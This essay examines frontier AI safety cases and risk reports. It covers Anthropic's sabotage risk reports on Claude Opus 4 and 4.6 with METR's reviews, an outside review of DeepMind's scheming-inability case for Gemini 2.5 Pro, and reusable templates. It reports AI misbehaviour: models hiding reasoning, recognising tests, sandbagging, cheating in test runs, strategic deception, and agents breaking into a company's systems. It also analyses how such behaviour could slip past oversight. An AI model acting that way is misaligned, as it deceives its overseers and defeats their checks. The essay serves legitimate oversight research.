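In October 2025 Anthropic published a rehearsal of the affirmative case that its policy then required for more capable models. It covered Claude Opus 4, which had not reached the threshold for requiring one, so no decision depended on the result. It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that they called it a "risk report" because they were describing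 the existing risk, not claiming that it met a level fixed in advance.

The work took six months. The authors drew on hundreds of people, and the result ran to 60 pages, according to a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Anthropic (2025) rested the argument on three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
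- On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The authors then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data or distorting decisions inside a government. For each, they judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, Anthropic's ability to notice and respond, and the particular circumstances. They could not agree on a numerical probability, but concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

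In one experiment, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task along with a harmful side task that it had to complete without getting caught. When the model reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. The researchers were not highly confident that they had drawn out the model's full ability. For each claim, they also asked whether a deceptive model could have produced the same evidence.

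### What outside reviewers changed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the pilot over about two months. Anthropic gave it the uncut report, a draft of an internal review, and unpublished evidence. METR also listed the assumptions it needed to make and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

Some of the assumptions concerned whether training had pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because much of the reassurance about Opus 4 came from reading its written reasoning. Anthropic's staff had six months, full access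 and no release date to meet, but they did not catch this error about their own training until METR questioned them.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might hide its motives without writing out a plan, because it could learn to do so in training and act without visible reasoning. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the evidence from tests of its goals. METR accepted the conclusion largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models gave no reason for alarm. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the rest.

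Bowman and colleagues say the exercise also supported changes to how later models were trained, meant to keep the models' written reasoning honest and readable. The York engineers want safety cases to lead to this kind of change.

When METR published its review, it had interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and it could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. Reviewers who depend on a company's answers can catch honest mistakes, but they would struggle against a company that set out to mislead them.

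### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but supported that conclusion differently. Only one of the pilot's three general claims was about the model's goals, while three of the new report's four were about whether the model had dangerous goals or could hide them from Anthropic's tests. As its models became more capable, Anthropic could rely less on arguing that they were unable to carry out sabotage and needed more confidence in their motives, which are harder to test.

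METR objected mainly to that part of the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR warns that Opus 4.6 may recognise artificial test scenarios, and that Anthropic had not investigated how far this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It said it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

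METR also objected to a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone at the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. If nobody questioned the other eleven in the same way, the process could only lower the number of employees who said the model could replace a researcher.

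METR still agreed with the conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is a weaker version of the reasoning that reassured people about the Nimrod. No one had that record of public use when Anthropic decided to release the model in February, so METR's agreement in March can't show that the argument was strong enough then.

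Anthropic replied to more than two dozen questions and revised its report by 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the eight was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly which abilities sabotage would require, in terms a test could contradict. The doubt about artificial tests remained. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, a power METR hopes to reduce to a right to remove confidential details. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

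In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In an updated version of the review, METR again doubted that staff surveys could provide strong evidence, and said Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before automating it fully. Neither the section nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

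### Can a risk report fail?

Greenblatt sets out the main objection to his own proposal. Companies can hide unwelcome evidence or not look for it, so outsiders will often have little evidence. Under a safety case requirement, that sounds like a reason to stop. But the writer of a risk report can truthfully say that there is no compelling sign of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

He replies that a focus on safety cases would in practice produce bad ones, and that few people would take strong action because a safety case was poor. He may be right, but his reply doesn't restore the burden of proof. It only suggests that the burden would have achieved less than its supporters hope. His own proposal offers a partial remedy, since he wants developers to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. If a law required every risk report to state whether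 the developer can still make that argument, the writer would have to make one claim that could turn out false, and readers could no longer take silence as reassurance.

Others doubt that the choice of document changes what people write. A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied to Greenblatt that a new name would hardly make researchers discuss extreme dangers more than they already do. The staff survey partly supports this reader, because the model's system card recorded the five answers that changed, and METR thought the wording in the risk report overstated the result. The pilot partly supports Greenblatt. According to the pilot, its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions than about long schemes, and the hardest danger to rule out was a model leaking secrets to harm the company. These admissions were candid, but the pilot was a practice exercise and no release depended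 on it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising a thin version of the method. Their method already has the writer collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he asks for. They think his complaint echoes, intentionally or not, an old debate about paper safety in their own field. They also object to a suggestion in the AI literature that reviewers should consider a risk case alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and British authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, reviewed the idea and rejected it.

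They are right that a good safety case contains the evidence Greenblatt wants. But his forecast is about companies under commercial pressure, which may well produce thin safety cases. The Nimrod's safety case was thin too, although it came from an industry that knew the established method. The ministry's rejection of risk cases doesn't settle much either, since its own regulator admits that military safety cases are too often poor.

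### Safety cases under another name?

Bowman, the pilot's lead author, called the pilot a safety case in the title of his talk. The description fits in most respects. The authors make a claim, support it with evidence and reasoning, and state the conditions under which it would cover later models. They judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

The pilot has no standard for how much risk is acceptable, such as the ceiling in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and a reader can't tell whether "not negligible" is too much. METR could dispute Anthropic's risk estimate but had no agreed limit to compare it with.

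The Anthropic reports also fall short of Greenblatt's proposal. The company's own staff wrote them, and both sabotage reports open by arguing that the model poses no significant risk. In all three documents that METR reviewed, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, so nobody yet knows whether its staff would write, or its managers would publish, a report concluding that the risk is high.

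METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to what Greenblatt wants. In it, outsiders assessed the danger of AI agents acting against the wishes of the companies that use them internally. The assessment covered one month and was not tied to any model's release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline next time.

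## Does writing the argument out expose weak evidence?

Supporters and critics of safety cases disagree about what happens when a developer has to write its reasoning down, and one published example allows a partial test. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. About a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the argument as outsiders and found weaknesses in almost every part of it (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). DeepMind had already pointed out half of the specific doubts they listed.

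The closest precedent the reviewers knew of was METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports, so a good deal rests on this single example.

### How DeepMind argued

DeepMind made an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that even if the model had bad goals, it lacked the skills to pursue them covertly and cause severe harm. DeepMind didn't try to prove that the model had good goals, which would have been much harder. The harms it considered were that a model working inside an AI company could plant flaws in the company's software, distort its research, or steer its staff into bad decisions.

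In one branch of the argument, DeepMind claims that to do such harm, a model needs both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. In the other, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind cited expert consensus to support the need for situational awareness, and compared the model with human employees to support the need for stealth. The researchers reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill.

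DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. In a typical awareness test, an agent can finish its task only by noticing something about its own set-up, such as a limit in its settings. In the stealth tests, the model has to reach a goal without raising suspicion. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the awareness tests and did worse than people at stealth.

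Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind is 90% confident that the model lacks awareness and 90% confident that it lacks stealth. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is only 1%. If DeepMind is also 70% confident that severe harm requires both, its confidence in the whole argument is about 69%, and further testing could raise it to 70% at most. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on the claim that harm requires both abilities, which no test of the model can settle.

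### Six people, one day a week

Six reviewers, working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

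The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. It requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. The team then described the system the claim was about, worked out how such a system could cause harm, checked each step of the argument, weighed the evidence and built counter-cases. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

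The full method may not have been necessary to find the main problems. When the reviewers compared notes after their first reading, they already had many of the concerns they later developed in detail. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

The pace of review is also awkward for a developer. DeepMind meant its argument to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, and one round of review took three months. By the time the review appeared in April 2026, Google had already published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, a later model.

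### A claim without clear limits

DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, its researchers said that a self-driving car crash wouldn't count and that the permanent destruction of humanity would, and left it to society to decide where between them to set the threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

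The reviewers also couldn't tell what system the claim covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model together with its memory, tools, permissions and monitors. "Internal deployment" might mean use inside DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The reviewers drew up their own description of the system with eleven components, including the people who assign and check its work, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. That is slightly too harsh, since the model ran as an agent with access to files in the awareness tests, and the reviewers say elsewhere that DeepMind "mainly" tested the model in isolation.

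The main claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", does not mention scheming. The reviewers thought this breadth was deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This let them raise cases that involve no scheming. In one, an engineer's coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service and submits a plausible summary, and a colleague approves the change. When load varies normally, the service fails for hospitals, airlines and payment companies. The agent could cause this failure without stealth or situational awareness.

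DeepMind could fix much of this by rewording. A claim limited to scheming, in a named set of teams, with a stated threshold for harm, would avoid several of the objections. But the vagueness matters for the decision, because a manager who reads that the model "could not cause severe harm" may rely on that claim in situations DeepMind never examined.

### The comparison with human employees

DeepMind's diagram labels the evidence for its premise about human oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both but found only a short paragraph asserting the premise. They called it "an intuitive analogy" and listed its assumptions: that ordinary oversight has stopped severe harm by insiders, that companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as people, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

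They contrast this with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change went through an approved channel without anyone needing to hide it, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

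These examples are weaker evidence than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss is under half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and nobody at either company was trying to cause damage. CrowdStrike does refute the premise as worded in DeepMind's diagram, that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. But DeepMind could adopt a narrower premise, that ordinary oversight stops people who set out to do severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The accidents are only indirect evidence against that premise. They show that a dangerous change can pass normal checks, so a saboteur might get one through by making it look like a mistake, but they don't show how often this would work. A closer match, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is the trader at the French bank Société Générale who hid unauthorised bets that lost the bank billions of euros.

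The reviewers' argument is stronger on how AI systems differ from employees. AI agents can act faster than people and produce more work than reviewers can read, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Oversight may also weaken over time, because AI systems help write the monitoring and testing tools that companies use to oversee later ones. In DeepMind's own test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which gives some cause for concern.

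The reviewers also doubted that harm requires both abilities. A stealthy model with no awareness of its situation might find the information it needs in its instructions, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They therefore wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities. With the invented figures above, this requirement would lower DeepMind's confidence from 99% to 81%, before accounting for any doubt about the tests.

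### How much the tests support

The reviewers asked of each piece of evidence whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the answers in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. The grades fell as the claims moved closer to what a manager needs to know:

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate support |
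| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak support |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind tested for | Moderate support |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak support |

One reason for the low grades is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. This overlap weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has basic awareness, that an aware model fails any given test half the time, and that an unaware one always fails. If a model fails eleven independent tests, the chance that it is aware drops to about 1 in 8,000. If it fails three independent tests, the chance drops only to about 3%, which is roughly 250 times higher.

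Most of the awareness tests also run in a single session, while a deployed agent may learn about its surroundings over weeks through its memory and the documents people give it. A model may fail a test because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even though it understands its situation.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim. They judged a third less useful because a model could fail it through poor planning. They were inconsistent about the other two, writing in one appendix that the results barely distinguish between the possible explanations and in another that they count weakly against DeepMind's claim. The two reviewers who did this grading said the exercise helped them think but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

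A deeper problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. To do this, a model would need some awareness of its situation, which is one of the abilities DeepMind was testing for. Low scores could therefore mean either that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this awareness or that it had enough to fail on purpose. A model that sandbagged could fail both sets of tests, so the second set would be a poor backup for the first. DeepMind named sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument for ruling it out.

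### Ten doubts that DeepMind had already listed

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and marked ten as ones DeepMind had itself noted. The DeepMind researchers had written that an AI might act too quickly for human overseers, have more chances to do harm than a person would, or have a superhuman skill that humans can't follow. They had also written that economic pressure might lead a company to oversee its AI less closely, that the tests might be too specific, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. They advised readers to take those scores "with a pinch of salt" and called their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".

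This is good evidence that writing out a safety argument can help readers find its weak points, as supporters expect. Whatever prompted the list, the paper links its doubts to particular steps in the argument, so a reader can see what fails if a doubt is right. The reviewers found the paper unusually explicit about what could defeat its argument, compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

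But DeepMind didn't resolve the ten defeaters. It called them important and said the argument would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate how much risk each one left or explain why that risk was acceptable. In Assurance 2.0, as in the older practice it builds on, someone has to either answer a defeater or explicitly accept the residual risk. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind had accepted it, because the paper doesn't record a decision.

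Listing unanswered doubts is still better than leaving them out. A weaker writer would have omitted them, and a requirement that penalised candour would teach writers to do the same. A useful rule would let a developer leave a doubt open as long as the developer says how likely the doubt is to be right and who accepted the consequences.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then built three counter-cases to show that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause a disaster.

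The first objection is to the tests, and it combines the problems of sandbagging and overlap with general doubts about relying on behavior alone. Where a failure could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show that its probability is around one in a billion. If no attempt fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testing alone would need about three billion attempts without a failure. This is a fair objection to the strong wording of DeepMind's claim, but nobody could currently meet that standard for a frontier model, so reviewers who applied it strictly would reject every safety case for one, however careful.

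The second concerns human oversight. The reviewers found weaknesses in the comparison with employees, and also pointed out that DeepMind didn't say who checks the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the system down. Without those details, nobody can test whether oversight is as strong as the argument assumes.

The third is that a company can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm from evidence about the product alone. The York engineers make the same general complaint, but here the reviewers apply it to one model through four possible failures:

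- The company updates the model, and the test results no longer apply.
- The test software is faulty, or a model working inside the company has tampered with it.
- Commercial pressure leads managers to relax the controls.
- The staff lack the skills or the safety culture to notice problems.

Any one of these could undermine a set of perfect scores, but DeepMind may well keep records that answer some of them. The reviewers had only what it had published, so they could criticise its reasoning but couldn't check its facts or tell a missing safeguard from an unpublished one. METR could question Anthropic's staff, and it caught a factual error about training that no reader of a published argument could have found.

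The reviewers left the detailed diagrams of two counter-cases out of their paper to save space, so readers can't check the counter-cases as closely as the reviewers could check DeepMind's argument.

### What a list of passed tests would have hidden

Google has also published something close to a list for the same tests. In the main results table of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the row on misalignment shows that the model solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges and did not reach the critical level. Someone who read only that row could not know that the conclusion depends on a comparison with human employees, and would find it hard to notice that the row lists four stealth tests while another passage of the report lists five.

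The reviewers' main findings differ in how much they owe to the written argument:

| Weakness | What exposed it | Would a bare list of passed tests show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm may not require both abilities | DeepMind stated the premise | No |
| The oversight premise rests on an analogy | DeepMind stated the premise and labelled its evidence | No |
| "Severe harm" and the setting are undefined | The wording of the main claim | No, because a list makes no such claim |
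| Nine of the eleven awareness tests are alike | DeepMind's descriptions of the tests | Only if it described each test |
| Human comparison scores are few and noisy | DeepMind's own caveats | Only if it kept the caveats |
| Evidence about process and organisation is missing | Comparison with other industries | Perhaps, to a reader who knew what to expect |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for requiring safety cases, because they concern the inference from test results to safety. The fourth and fifth rows give less support, because a detailed test report with no safety argument would have exposed the same problems.

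Critics can answer that DeepMind published the safety case with these weaknesses in it. Writing out the argument didn't lead DeepMind to define severe harm, describe the oversight or find better evidence for the premise about employees. If a regulator had required a safety case and accepted this one, it would have had a clear but poorly supported argument. The reviewers needed four person-months to set out the problems in full, and they did it voluntarily.

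How serious these faults are depends on what DeepMind wrote the document for. The reviewers couldn't establish whether it had supported the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, Google's published summary of the model, cites it, but the paper may have been a research exercise, and Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its framework. Missing hazard logs and risk targets are a minor fault in a research paper but a serious one in the justification for a release. The reviewers said they held the document to the stricter standard. The weak analogy about oversight would be a problem either way.

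The reviewers are also not neutral about the method. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and people who set out to break an argument will usually find something. Readers can check the reviewers' most specific findings against DeepMind's paper, which limits how much their preferences matter. But nobody gave a second team the same test results without the argument to see what it would miss. That experiment would cost little by the standards of frontier AI, and it would separate the value of a written argument from that of having six motivated people read the evidence.

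### What happened to the argument afterwards

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. The documents it released after making the argument show how the argument fared, though most of them predate the review.

In November 2025 Google used the argument again for Gemini 3 Pro. It repeated the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, citing the 2025 paper, and reran the tests on an earlier version of the model. It described this work as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk to the results. Yet the argument influenced a judgement. When outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", Google's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough in those two areas.

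Outside testers gave Google some support for this, since they also thought Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging AI research. But the passage on deception uses DeepMind's conclusion as a reason not to worry about a worrying result, without mentioning the ten doubts DeepMind had listed six months earlier.

Google published less about its next model. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers got only a quick summary of the framework tests. Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on AI research and misalignment without giving details, and said the model was too inconsistent to qualify for the critical level. The public explanation had shrunk from a full paper to part of a report and then to a summary while the models improved. The reviewers worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing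 their safety cases, but Google had started publishing less before their review appeared.

Google introduced its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness in April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. Risk assessments at that level cover high-risk use inside the company and may consider the model's tendencies and Google's defences as well as the model's abilities. That is broader than the 2025 argument and closer to what the reviewers wanted. But a tracked level doesn't require a safety case, even though DeepMind's 2025 argument was about the same danger.

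Some of the reviewers have since tried to reuse DeepMind's argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code. They chose to study the danger of scheming partly because DeepMind's safety case was available as a component. While developing the part about overseeing the agent's code, they withdrew the justification for oversight that they had inherited. They concluded that such a company would benefit from a developer's safety case to build on, and that frontier developers don't currently provide one.

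## Do templates sharpen the argument or replace it?

The robot maker in the reviewers' example wanted a safety case it could build on, and most developers would also rather not start from scratch. A template is an outline of a safety case with the claims already arranged, so the writer only supplies the details of a particular system. A pattern is a smaller reusable piece, such as a standard way of arguing that several safeguards together provide enough protection. Both can remind writers of steps they would have forgotten, but a writer can also fill in a template without asking whether its reasoning applies to the new model.

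### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how a developer could argue that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, so it has to hold even if the model has no safeguards. The researchers offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims might turn out false.

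The argument starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk and works down to test scores. The developer splits the top claim by type of danger, and Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber branch. They don't define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI.

They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that experts already know, and novel ones. Because nobody can list novel attacks in advance, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

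For conventional attacks, the developer describes scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The model counts as dangerous if it raises this person's ability to that of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

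Nobody can test that directly, so the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver hunts for a hidden string in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer sets a pass mark that matches the more skilled attacker, ideally by measuring how real people score, and shows that the model stays below it. The developer must also show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, using good prompts, software tools and extra training on worked solutions. That training also helps rule out sandbagging, since a model would struggle to hide an ability while being trained to use it.

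| Step | What the writer supplies | What the writer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Divide cyber risk | Plans for monitoring, revision and emergencies | Conventional and novel attacks cover everything |
| Choose scenarios | Attackers, methods, targets and expert review | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere |
| Choose tasks and pass marks | Challenges, human scores and expert opinion | If the tasks and the pass mark are sound, nothing else about the test matters |
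| Run the tests | Scores, records and independent checks | Weak effort by testers and sandbagging are the only important causes of misleadingly low scores |

The entry in the first row is true by definition. Goemans and colleagues openly leave the entries in the last two rows as assumptions without evidence. The assumption about the easiest attacks is the most doubtful, because a model might explain things badly to a beginner and still save a skilled group weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of scenarios, and a careful writer would question this assumption, but a writer could fill in every field without considering it.

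The branch on novel attacks, which Feakins and colleagues criticised for attaching evidence directly to a claim, has a worse gap. The claim is that the model poses no risk of a novel attack, but the evidence describes how the developer would react to one. A developer could therefore have excellent monitoring and emergency plans without giving any reason to believe the claim. Goemans and colleagues themselves point out that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They leave the template's user to answer both defeaters.

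### Models that no longer fit the template

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, developers relied largely on inability arguments. Some of the template's supporting remarks were also about the models of 2024, such as the judgement that frontier models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag.

The template plainly no longer fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026. Agents that can break into a real company would almost certainly give a data analyst more than beginner-level help, and an inability argument can't rely on the safeguards that would stop them after release. By August, eWeek was reporting in a headline that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold.

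A developer of such a model has to argue either that its safeguards prevent the harm or that the model can be relied on not to cause it. The list of attackers and targets is still useful for that argument, but a low test score is no longer the reason to believe the model is safe. A developer tempted to keep the outline could change the scenario, but the new claim might be true and still not cover the data analyst. The developer might, for example, claim only that the model can't raise an experienced professional to the level of a government's hackers.

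### What developers gain from reuse

Shared outlines make safety cases easier to compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. If two companies define the attacker and the pass mark the same way, a reader can see which model came closer to the limit.

A template also makes omissions easier to notice. One with fields for the harm and the system would have prompted DeepMind to define both, or at least left a visible blank. Reviewers could then have spent more time on the comparison with human employees, which needed careful thought.

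*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method those reviewers used, takes reuse further by separating general "theories" from the safety case for a particular system. A theory might explain when engineers can rely on static analysis, which checks software without running it. Experts can examine the theory once, and each later writer can concentrate on assembling the case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines theories as reusable templates that a writer can insert into a larger case.

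The method requires a check that a plain template does not. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a reviewer has to confirm that the theory is valid in the new context and that the writer has met its criteria. DeepMind cited no outside theories, so the reviewers skipped this check. But they treated DeepMind's premise that harm requires both stealth and situational awareness as an unstated theory, and searched for counter-examples to it. If the premise had come from a library, DeepMind could have started with a record of where it held and others' objections to it.

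Reusing an argument can also make mistakes less likely but more widespread when they occur. Suppose ten companies each write their own argument for the same step, and each argument has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one company has made one, but practically no chance that all ten have. If they instead all copy one carefully reviewed argument with a 2% chance of such a mistake, the chance that any of them is wrong falls to 2%, but if one is wrong, all ten are, and comparing their safety cases won't reveal it. The companies are better off on average, provided somebody keeps looking for mistakes in the shared argument after they adopt it.

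### Turning accepted arguments into rules

Clymer's early paper on AI safety cases suggested "concretising" arguments into hard standards. Once reviewers had accepted an argument, later developers could follow it as a rule. This would save work, and a regulator with few experts could enforce the rule.

Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, while a safety case has to change with the system and its setting. If an accepted argument becomes a rule, the developer only has to show that it followed the rule, so the safety case turns back into a list of steps.

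They are not against standards or reuse in general. They plan further work on argument patterns and would like something like the car industry's safety integrity levels for AI. Under that system, engineers assess a hazard and then work out how much the risk has to fall. Such a standard fixes the amount of protection, and the developer still has to argue that a particular model achieves it. Clymer's proposal would also fix the argument, and doing so is harder to defend for models whose abilities change within months.

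### When a copied assumption stops being true

Suppose a company released a model last year with a safety case based on the cyber template. In tests, the model exploited a realistic flaw in 1% of attempts, and a person had to guide it through each one. The writer estimated that an attacker with a few weeks could make about ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, and the company accepted that risk.

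This year's model also succeeds in 1% of attempts, so the writer copies the argument and changes the model's name. But the new model can complete an attempt on its own, for about $5 in computing costs. The data analyst's $1,000 now pays for 200 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 87%.

The two safety cases have the same score and identical wording. The estimate of ten attempts was sound only because the old model couldn't work without supervision, but nobody had written down that condition. Goemans and colleagues partly foresaw this problem. They want the writer to justify the choice of test set-ups, including tests of the model as an independent agent, and they list larger or more frequent attacks among the things their framework doesn't yet handle. A writer would probably catch the mistake by reconsidering the set-ups, but not by copying last year's justification.

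*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record that would help. For each defeater, the writer notes the assumptions behind it, its severity, and any reason for dismissing it, so that reviewers can reopen the question when the context changes. In this example, the writer would record "ten attempts, because the model needs constant guidance", and the company would test whether each new model still needs that guidance.

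The check is harder for a company that builds on someone else's model. *A Structured Approach* notes that the company doesn't control whether the supplier updates the model, so it can't freeze the version it assessed. One of the paper's proposals is to connect safety claims to measurements that continue after release. That would work for the success rate only if the company knew beforehand that supervision mattered and also measured how much the model needed.

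The reviewers who reused DeepMind's argument for the robot maker did make such a check, but they had already spent months criticising the original and knew where to look.

### Safety cases that language models write

If writers can fill in a template without much thought, a language model can probably fill it in too. Odu, Lethbridge and Hemmati (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, found that two OpenAI models could produce assurance cases that followed a given pattern, though they fell short of human experts. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any important property, such as security.)

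More recent work gives the model a company's own documents. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren et al., 2026) tries this on a wildfire monitoring system that has to meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The model searched the maker's files and drafted 70 assurance cases covering seven legal requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these drafts, 307 (86%) cited a source in the files.

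Ikhwantri and colleagues say this figure measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. Even for tracing, it is less impressive than it looks. A case contains about five pieces of evidence on average, so if the 49 gaps fell at random, roughly half of the cases would have at least one piece with no source. The gaps are still useful, since each may point to a test that the company never ran or never recorded.

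The researchers also trained a small model to judge whether one statement supports another. It agreed with an independent auditor's records 88% of the time, but on only 24 pairs of statements, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 97%. The product's owner rated a sample of the model's predictions and judged only 42% technically correct. The owner is also a co-author, so bias would more likely have raised that figure than lowered it.

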